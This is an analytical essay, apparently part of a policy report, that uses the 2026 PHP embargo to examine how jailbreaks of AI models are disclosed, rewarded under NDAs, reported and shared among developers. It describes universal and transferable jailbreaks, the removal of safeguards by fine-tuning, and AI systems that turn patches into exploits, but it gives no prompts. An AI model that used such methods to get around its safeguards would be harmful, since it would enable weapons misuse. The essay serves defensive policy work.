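By mid-October, many people outside the PHP team and the firms that had reported the flaws knew about them. Distributors had the patch so that their users could update immediately. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, describes a months-long effort to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. Telling the largest hosts early protects the most sites per person told, but owners of small sites learn last, and more people are able to leak the details.

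The embargo failed in several places within a day:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 20, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers began circulating online with the wrong release time and an inflated severity score |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, then deleted it, but copies spread |
| Early on October 21 | The distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix |
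| October 21, 14:00 | PHP published the patches, a day earlier than planned |

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first leak contained no technical details. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, writing that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". The video revealed more, and the Foundation says the video sped up attempts to write an attack. The Foundation examined several of these attempts on Tuesday evening and found none that worked.

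Chainguard committed a different kind of breach by releasing the repaired software while most PHP users were still waiting for the patch. Anyone could compare it with the old version to find out what had changed. The distributor had received the patch legitimately, and in such cases an agreement offers no protection beyond the recipient's good faith. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

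After the leak, PHP announced the release time and the severity score of 9.2 out of 10, but did not describe the flaws or name the affected versions. Publishing the fix at once would have left many users with no easy way to install it, because distributors were still packaging it. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the team as reserving the right to release earlier if details became public or attacks appeared. The announcement created what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but the leak had already drawn attention to PHP, and site owners needed the warning.

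Partial secrecy also misled defenders. Daubois found that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details site owners needed. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting that was relevant to only one of the two flaws. None of the write-ups Daubois read included the temporary protection that the official advisory listed first for the other flaw. Once a leak has started, a software maker may do less harm by publishing a temporary protection early than by staying silent, provided the protection doesn't reveal how the attack works.

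### What site operators did

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 as a precaution. Drupal's *Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)* (2026) told users of its website software to set aside time to update as soon as the patch came out. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed.

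Many servers could not simply install the official patch. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of which disclosed a version that PHP no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, which would leave them exposed to a flaw the advisory had made public.

### The attacks that followed

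At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on October 17, four days before the patch and three days before the rumours. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Sharing the details with fewer people would help against theft but not against independent discovery.

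More attempts came after the leak. The security firm OffSeq runs decoy servers that record attacks. Its report, *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), puts the first request resembling an attack at 21:57 UTC on October 20, about two hours after Calif's video and 16 hours before the patch. The decoys were too simple for an attack to succeed, so they could record only attempts. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patch came out.

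Very few of those attempts are known to have worked. By October 28, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts against the company's sensors from 414 addresses, and confirmed two successes, both from the same address. These figures show why counts of attempts are a poor measure of harm, but they don't give a success rate for real websites, because an attempt can succeed only on a sensor that runs vulnerable software.

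The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed on October 26 that attackers were exploiting both flaws. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) found that the mass exploitation many had feared had not materialised by October 27. On October 28, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the U.S. government.

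Whittaker concludes that the embargo "largely held" and that coordinated disclosure worked. That seems fair if the aim was to get patches to large hosts before most attackers had a working method. But the flaws were difficult to exploit, so it's hard to tell how much of the good outcome came from secrecy.

A related critical flaw became public on October 23, two days after the patches and before a fix was ready. PHP was still preparing one on November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). A published patch can lead researchers and attackers to related flaws, so the end of an embargo may be a bad time to have any unfixed.

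### Does disclosure lead to more attacks?

A single case can't settle this, and even larger studies are hard to interpret because people choose which flaws to publish early. The existing evidence suggests that publishing a flaw attracts more attackers, while keeping it secret does little to stop those who already know about it.

Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched records from 11 million computers for attacks that had used a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The study covers only flaws that attackers had already found, so it can't show what would have happened to a flaw that only defenders knew about.

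*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used decoy computers to compare attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch and published flaws with one. Patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average. Patching a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks that then faded, whereas patching one that was already public reduced attacks. The spike probably occurred because attackers, as well as users, learn about a flaw from its patch.

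Ransbotham and Mitra (2011) came closest to testing coordinated disclosure itself. In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, they analysed security alerts from 960 clients of a U.S. security company. Immediate public disclosure made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more of the clients' systems, but it slightly reduced the total number of attacks. Defenders who learn of a flaw early can protect themselves, which may explain the lower total.

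Disclosure also pressures vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The PHP team's two-year delay fits that result.

The content of a disclosure may matter as much as its timing. The security site rfxn kept field notes on a 2026 flaw in cPanel, a tool for managing web hosting. It recorded 17 days of quiet probing before the vendor disclosed the flaw, then a 72-hour surge once somebody published working attack code. This is one case with no comparison, but it supports Project Zero's practice of withholding technical details for a while after the patch.

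### From patch to attack

An embargo gives users little protection after the patch comes out if attackers can use the patch to find the flaw faster than users install it. Google's security company Mandiant calculated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Those averages leave out flaws with no known attacks, so they overstate the danger of a typical flaw.

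AI can shorten the time further. In August 2025 the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet described a system in which AI models used a flaw's published advisory and patch to write and test an attack. It produced working attacks in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each. Models have improved considerably since then.

Most attackers seem to have taken longer to exploit the PHP flaws. GreyNoise's vulnerable sensors recorded no successful attack until October 28, a week after the patch. Defenders can still have several days when flaws are difficult to exploit, but they would be unwise to count on it. As that time shrinks, it becomes more important to have patches ready everywhere at the hour of publication, which requires telling more distributors in advance.

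### Where the comparison with AI models fails

Researchers and developers have proposed extending coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks. This should be easier than with PHP in one respect, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can change the safeguards for every user at once. It does not have to release a fix that attackers can study or wait for millions of site owners to install it.

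A jailbreak often has no complete patch. A programmer can correct the faulty code in PHP, but a model's behaviour comes from training, and blocking one set of prompts may leave a reworded version working. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did not stop the reported technique every time. The parties to an embargo would therefore have to agree on how much protection is enough before they publish.

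A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that attacks developed on small, openly available models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. One team wrote a PHP fix that everyone could use, but AI developers have to build and test their own, so publishing the details when the first developer finishes would expose the rest. Waiting for the slowest could keep the details secret for a very long time.

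Downloadable models are the most difficult case because their developers can't recall copies that people already have. Outdated PHP servers pose a similar problem, but their owners have a reason to upgrade because they would be the victims of an attack. Someone who wants to misuse a downloadable model has a reason to keep the vulnerable copy, so a working jailbreak for that model never becomes safe to publish the way a patched software flaw eventually does.

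Keeping the prompts secret may achieve little for such a model anyway, because a skilled user can often remove its safeguards by further training. The stronger reason to withhold the prompts is that they might also work on more capable models that their developers still control. The embargo could then end once those developers had adequate protections in place. The chemical text in the contractor's report would need a separate decision, because no fix makes it safe.

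## Jailbreak bounties, non-disclosure agreements and plans for a clearinghouse

The contractor who found the universal jailbreak might never be able to publish it, unlike a software researcher who keeps a flaw secret under embargo and can expect to publish it eventually. OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks that extract knowledge of biological or other CBRN weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal what they find, and it can bind them indefinitely.

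### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned its temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into a permanent private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models. The latest published terms offer $50,000, double the earlier amount, for a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety test the company has set in advance (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants submit their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The original terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a single prompt to get answers to all five test questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

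Anthropic's bounty works in much the same way. Its 2025 announcement, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of unreleased classifiers. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an outside critique, puts the more recent maximum at $35,000 and describes the test as a fixed set of harmful biological questions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes Anthropic's especially broad rule against disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

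Fixed questions make grading easier, presumably because the company already knows what a dangerous answer would contain. But the contractor tried the jailbreak only on chemical weapons, and to claim OpenAI's reward would have to join the programme and make the same prompt work on biology.

People outside these programmes have fewer options. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and tells researchers to apply to its private ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that someone who isn't accepted, or won't sign, has nowhere to report a CBRN jailbreak safely. That slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. The company's help centre still listed it in November 2026. Anthropic's May 2026 policy on security flaws also gives an email address for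 jailbreaks. The form covers only biology, so the contractor would have to send the chemical weapons report to that address.

### Anthropic's open channel for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 differently. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, through the channel that Anthropic opened after the export controls. Anthropic does not pay for submissions to this channel.

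| | OpenAI's biology bounty | Anthropic's CBRN bounty | Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants and invited researchers | Anyone |
| Reward | $50,000 | Reportedly up to $35,000 | None |
| Publication | The NDA covers prompts, outputs, findings and communications | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
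| Telling other affected developers | Not clearly allowed | Not clearly allowed | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the contrast better than the severity of the risks does. After the government intervened, Anthropic badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks, and nothing comparable has happened with biology.

No fix makes weapons instructions safe, which is a good reason to keep biological outputs secret for longer than the details of a software flaw. But that doesn't explain why a researcher should need permission to say that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

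The cyber channel may also be less open than it looks, because Anthropic can influence when researchers publish. In its policy on ordinary security flaws, the company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for replying. If the cyber channel works the same way, a slow reply could delay publication indefinitely. The CERT Coordination Center sets a default disclosure deadline of 45 days to prevent such delays.

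### The case for non-disclosure agreements

The companies' announcements don't explain why the agreements are so broad, but there are plausible reasons. Reworded versions of a jailbreak may still work after a fix, which could justify restricting even "resolved" findings. Anthropic's participants have also tested classifiers before release, so a careless participant could help attackers prepare before the system was public. Leaked test questions would also be hazardous because they would reveal which knowledge specialists worry about most.

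Anthropic said it kept its 2025 programme invite-only so that it could give timely feedback. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the company has also warned that, without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Jailbreak bounties are still modest compared with what OpenAI pays elsewhere. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in November to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws.

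Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before the fix could cause serious harm, but they object to how much the non-disclosure agreements cover and how long they last.

### What the agreements prevent

One objection is that governments may not find out about jailbreaks. If Amazon's researchers had found the Fable 5 jailbreak under rules like those of the CBRN bounty, they would, on a plain reading, have needed Anthropic's consent before telling officials. A developer might favour such a rule, given how that episode went for Anthropic. But if officials learn of weapons-related jailbreaks only when a developer chooses to tell them, they can't easily check the developer's account of how serious the problem is.

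Other developers may not find out either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant may report a jailbreak to a second company whose model has the same weakness. A researcher worried about being sued will probably stay quiet, so the restriction does the most damage with the most dangerous jailbreaks, those that work on more than one company's models.

The companies also grade the submissions themselves, often against criteria that participants can't see. They have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A fixed test limits this somewhat, since a prompt must get answers to all the questions, but the company still decides whether an answer is good enough. Anthropic's draft severity scale is public but covers only cybersecurity. FAR.AI has contacts at many developers, but in Gleave's experience the developers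 listen, dispute the severity, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act.

This evidence comes largely from the authors' own dealings with the companies, and people who find jailbreaks for a living would benefit from looser terms. But the wording of the agreements supports their claims about disclosure. Their claim that companies understate severity is harder to assess, because the secrecy they object to also covers the severity grades.

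Keeping a single jailbreak secret may also protect less than it seems to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. An attacker facing such a model has little need for the contractor's prompts. The developer needs as many examples as possible to block whole families of jailbreaks, but strict terms may discourage people from sending them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a Hacker News user who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the NDA was "a lot to ask".

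### Reports that get no answer

Elsewhere, jailbreak reports may not reach anyone who can act on them. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI. The message included screenshots of several very harmful responses, with a redacted one showing that the model had given clear guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. The company may have read the report and fixed the model without telling him, but someone in that position can't know whether to warn anyone else.

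Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that a user could flag a bad response but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reasoning because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

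They suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, which could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect, mainly a warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's since-withdrawn support for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm.

### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

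They propose a narrower NDA that would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could notify governments and other affected developers at any time, and could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had passed.

Under these rules, the contractor could never publish the prompts or the chemical text. After the fix or the deadline, the contractor could say that a universal jailbreak had existed for a named model, and perhaps what family of methods it belonged to. Naming the family is an idea hazard, so someone would still have to judge how specific a description in "general terms" could be.

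Developers would also publish their grading criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and such decisions would appear in published totals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to run all year and cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI had already made its biology programme permanent when they published in August. Lastly, they ask developers to routinely share jailbreak data and defences with each other, which would build on an existing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

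In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would verify reporters' identities, grade submissions against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. After the embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward funded by the developers, and release figures on how often each model fails, how badly, and how long repairs take. It would be separate from Gold Eagle, the U.S. government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

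A disclosure deadline would put less pressure on AI developers than it does on software companies, because no responsible clearinghouse would publish a working weapons jailbreak. A developer that missed the deadline would risk only an embarrassing general description. Much of the pressure would have to come from publishing how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. Those figures would also show attackers which developers leave jailbreaks open longest, so it would be safer to publish them after a long delay.

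### FLARE-AI

One report can also reach many developers without a clearinghouse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that prepares a report and sends it to the organisations the reporter selects. The researchers first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, government agencies, security groups and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields.

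The figure for public disclosure is less encouraging than it looks because the survey covered the companies' general forms, including those for ordinary security flaws, but not the private CBRN bounties, which have NDAs. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. They also cite Piao, Li and Woods's study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, which found that many vendors had no clearly defined channel and others accepted only narrow categories of security flaw.

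Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found. They wanted it to be short, while the organisations that receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and reporters see only those relevant to their case.

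The reporter answers yes or no to whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The reporter then names the affected model and describes the problem, and the software produces a file that other organisations' systems can read. Based on the answers, the software suggests recipients, such as the model's developer, a security coordinator and an incident database. The reporter can change the list, or download the file without sending it. The design uses a simple form of tiered access, giving developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information.

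Most of this routing was not yet working when the team released the tool on July 1, 2026. The demonstration version delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

Easy routing would also create a risk for the contractor. FLARE-AI has a field for the steps that reproduce a flaw and lets reporters attach files, but none of its opening questions is about weapons. A contractor in a hurry could paste in the prompts and the chemical text and send both to several companies, each of which would then have to protect a copy.

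### Turning hazardous material away at intake

FLARE-AI blocks reports involving child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. If a reporter indicates that a report involves such material, the standard form won't let them continue and directs them to the appropriate authorities instead. Possessing such material can be a crime even when it serves as evidence, so accepting it could put both the reporter and the recipients in legal danger. Of the 12 systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters guidance on this.

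Some of the child safety experts the team consulted recommended splitting the report in two. The reporter would send the prompts and images to a specialist body, such as the U.S. National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and file a sanitised report with FLARE-AI. Some suggested removing free-text boxes from the sanitised version so that nobody could describe the material in detail.

When a report contains weapons-relevant output, splitting the report would be better than refusing all of it. Few readers of the contractor's report need the chemical text, so a form could exclude that part and accept the rest.

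However, the refusal would have to differ in other ways. A reporter can usually recognise child sexual abuse material but can't tell whether a page of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. The form would therefore need a question about subject matter, such as whether the report includes a model's answers about CBRN weapons, and would turn away some harmless text. It would also need to direct reporters elsewhere. Child protection has established bodies for this, but someone with weapons-relevant output may have only a developer's general inbox, and might post the output on social media if the form turned them away without giving a better address.

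In many cases nobody needs to copy the output into a report. FLARE-AI has an optional field for a session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its own logs. If the developer still has the log, its chemist can read the output there. This wouldn't work if the contractor had downloaded the model and run it on their own computer, or if an independent grader needed to see the output.

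### What a clearinghouse would add and what it would store

A clearinghouse could do several things that a routing tool can't. FLARE-AI relies on the reporter to say which models are affected, but the contractor may have tested only one. A clearinghouse with access to many models could try the prompts on all of them and alert only the developers whose models fail, so fewer people would receive a working jailbreak. It could also grade every company by the same standard and set a single date for the embargo to end. Its independence would need some protection because the developers would fund the rewards and help write the standard.

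A clearinghouse would have to hold the prompts to do this work, which would make it a target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues avoid this problem by not storing reports centrally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to host shared data for training classifiers, which would mean keeping a large collection of jailbreaks for years. They mention secure hosting but don't describe it.

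Routing spreads this risk among the recipients more than it removes it. A single secure store may well be safer than a dozen company inboxes, but a thief who broke into it would get everything at once. The clearinghouse could limit the loss by accepting harmful outputs only when a specialist has to grade them, keeping prompts on machines with no internet connection except when testing them, and deleting the prompts once every affected developer has a fix.

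Deleting old jailbreaks makes it harder to check whether new models repeat old failures, and harder for staff to spot duplicates, which often differ slightly in wording. Each developer could keep the prompts that worked on its own models and run those checks itself, leaving the clearinghouse with the grades, the dates and a general description. The clearinghouse would then have to trust developers to report the results honestly, or ask for the prompts back when it wanted to verify them.

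## How rival AI companies share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum

Six large developers can share jailbreaks privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. This channel does part of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to do, but only for members, and outsiders can't tell how well it works.

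### The agreement of March 2025

All six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle the agreement's scope and legal protections. Rivals that exchange information can violate antitrust law, which forbids collusion, or give away trade secrets. Before the agreement, the Forum had mostly briefed members on work that one of them had already published, such as Anthropic's findings on jailbreaks.

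The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, tampered training data and other ways of defeating a model's safeguards.
- **Threats**, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

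The contractor's prompts would count as a vulnerability. If a chemist found that the model's answer gave real uplift, that finding would count as a capability of concern. The Forum kept the scope narrow so that the teams working on these problems would get information they could act on.

### Limits on use

Most of the arrangements for software flaws limit access, as the Traffic Light Protocol does. The Forum limits access to its members and also limits what they may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses:

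1. detecting threats
2. developing models more safely
3. preparing incident response plans
4. evaluating models
5. strengthening safeguards
6. safety research
7. writing internal safety policies
8. monitoring for misuse
9. finding and repairing a company's own vulnerabilities

Limits on access determine who can read a jailbreak, and limits on use restrict what those readers may do with it. If Anthropic sends a jailbreak to Google, Google's engineers have to read it to test their own models. Access rules would not then stop Google's sales staff from mentioning it to Anthropic's customers, but the list of permitted uses would. Limits on use also matter for details of how a model gained a dangerous ability, because those details could help a rival build a more capable product.

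Limits on how members may use shared information mainly protect the company that shares it, and make it more willing to share. They do much less to protect the public from a leak, because a thief who breaks into a member's systems isn't bound by the agreement. For a working universal jailbreak, the number of people at each company who can open the file matters more, and the Forum has published no rule on that.

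Limits on use are also hard to enforce. One permitted use is generating artificial training data to close safety gaps, but outsiders examining a finished model couldn't easily tell whether the company used the data only for that.

It can also be hard to separate safety from commerce. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on theirs in breach of their terms of service. It isn't clear whether this sharing falls under the 2025 agreement. The Forum's executive director argues in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that such copying is a security threat because it transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. That's a fair point, but the companies also lose customers to the copies. A rule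 that permits only safety uses restricts them very little when their safety and commercial interests coincide.

### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is more useful to developers than a single one, since they can use a few examples to build some defences that block a whole class of jailbreaks. A leaked collection would also do much more damage. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members also used the information-sharing channel to develop test datasets and guidance on how models should answer "dual-use" prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum plans to share further tools that it considers too hazardous to publish.

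By May the Forum was crediting the channel with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. It hasn't published the text of the agreement, the number of jailbreaks shared, which companies sent or received them, or any measure of whether models became harder to jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies' safety practices, wrote in November 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear". Later updates clarify only some of these details. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

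Publishing figures calls for some caution because, with only six members, a count broken down by type of weapon or by month might reveal one company's problem. But a yearly total for all six, with the typical time between receiving a jailbreak and blocking it, would contain no prompts and would not single out any company. Without at least those figures, outsiders can't tell how much members use the channel.

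The Fable 5 dispute suggests that Forum members don't always use the sharing agreement. Amazon and Anthropic are both members, and Amazon found the kind of vulnerability that the agreement covers. Yet according to public accounts, only Amazon, Anthropic, the government and Moussouris had the written report up to the end of June. The other four members apparently didn't have it, even though Anthropic was by then testing whether one of OpenAI's models could find the same flaws. The case was unusually political, so it may not be representative of routine sharing, but it does show that companies can withhold the most contentious reports under a voluntary agreement.

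### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum argues that people confuse three activities and design poor systems as a result.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, before anything goes wrong | After an event that meets set criteria, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
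| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and repairing the fault |
| Who takes part | Companies, researchers and governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and anyone affected |

A developer that received the contractor's report might respond by blocking the technique and searching its logs for earlier use, and share the prompts with other developers so that they could test their models. If the event met a legal threshold, the developer would also report it to the authorities. The Forum uses "incident reporting" only for this last step, a formal notice to a government body, so the contractor's message to the developer wouldn't count.

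The Forum thinks voluntary sharing suits near misses better than compulsory reporting, because a broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators with minor reports and discourage companies from passing on early warnings. It also says that taking part in a sharing scheme shouldn't trigger a duty to report, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". Meserole asked Congress for related assurances, including guidance on what companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they give to agencies could become public.

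This argument is persuasive if it means only that sending a jailbreak to a competitor shouldn't by itself count as a reportable event. A company that had to notify a regulator every time it warned a rival would have a reason to stop warning rivals. But a company should still report any event that meets a legal threshold, whether or not it has shared the event through the Forum. If sharing excused a company from reporting, companies could use the Forum to keep incidents from regulators. The Forum doesn't ask for that exemption, but a carelessly worded law could create it.

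The Forum cites aviation as a model, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System supports part of its case, since pilots report more when they don't fear penalties. But NASA reads every report and publishes the narratives, so the system protects the people who report while still informing the government and the public.

### What a closed forum leaves out

The opposing worry is that a channel run by companies can give them the information they need while regulators and the public learn very little. The companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Nobody who oversees the Forum represents the people a jailbreak might harm.

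Meserole replies that many developers already have voluntary arrangements with the U.S. government, including with CAISI, and that strengthening these would be quicker than building new institutions. But these arrangements are bilateral, so each company gives the government its own account. An official might hear about two apparently minor jailbreaks from two companies without learning that both use the same technique, which works on all six companies' models. Members can see that pattern through the Forum, and it is probably what a government most needs to know.

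At the June 2026 hearing where Meserole testified, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern. He asked how the public would find out about AI failures in public infrastructure, given that companies would not be forthcoming (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Representative Delia Ramirez called for binding rules in place of voluntary pledges.

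CNAS proposes a central role for the government. Besides the intake process for jailbreaks, it wants CAISI and the NSA to meet monthly with developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The meetings would give officials an overall picture without requiring companies to hand over every prompt. A modest version could keep the existing channel and have the Forum regularly send CAISI a summary of which techniques work on several models and how long repairs take.

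### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Forum has published more detail on the related problem of how much to reveal about tests of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published ten days before the Forum announced the agreement, proposes three tiers. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information hazard or attention hazard. An asterisk in the paper's table marks facts that may change tier depending on the results.

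| Tier | Who may receive it | What it usually includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, field of biology, general methods, participants' background, models tested*, example tasks*, method of analysis*, main findings*, results on public tests, and limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, other developers, trusted researchers, key suppliers and go-betweens | Full accounts of how an attack might unfold*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results*, and techniques for getting better performance from the model* |
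| 3. Private | Those responsible for the safeguards, such as the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities*, training data and private datasets |

Unlike a scheme in which a non-profit vets each applicant, these guidelines leave it to whoever holds the information to decide whom to trust.

Test results can move a fact between tiers because they can affect whether publishing it is hazardous. Naming the models tested helps other researchers repeat the work, but if one of those models gives useful answers about a pathogen, an attacker could learn from the report which model to use. An example task can also move down a tier if it mentions a specific virus, although the evaluator may be able to redact the virus's name and publish the rest.

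Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more about their tests when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need the details to check a claim that suits the developer, and such a test has found little that an attacker could use. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk.

Readers may learn to draw conclusions from what a developer leaves out. If a developer normally names its models and then omits a name, people will guess why. Bostrom described this problem with visible concealment. A developer could avoid it by setting a fixed public format before the test and giving the same few facts whatever the result.

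The guidelines are also unclear about a case like the contractor's, in which the vulnerable model is already on sale. They favour naming a publicly available model, despite the added hazard, because outside security experts could then help. But elsewhere they advise against revealing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A sensible compromise would be to wait for the fix before naming the model, as the Forum does with findings that point to an exploitable flaw.

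The guidelines place specific vulnerabilities in the private tier at first, which excludes even trusted networks such as other developers. This seems to conflict with the 2025 agreement, which exists partly so that developers can tell each other about jailbreaks. But the guidelines allow private disclosure to parties whose decisions depend on the information, so the two are compatible if that includes a rival whose model has the same weakness. On a stricter reading, rivals would have to wait until the first developer had finished its repair, and their own models would stay exposed in the meantime.

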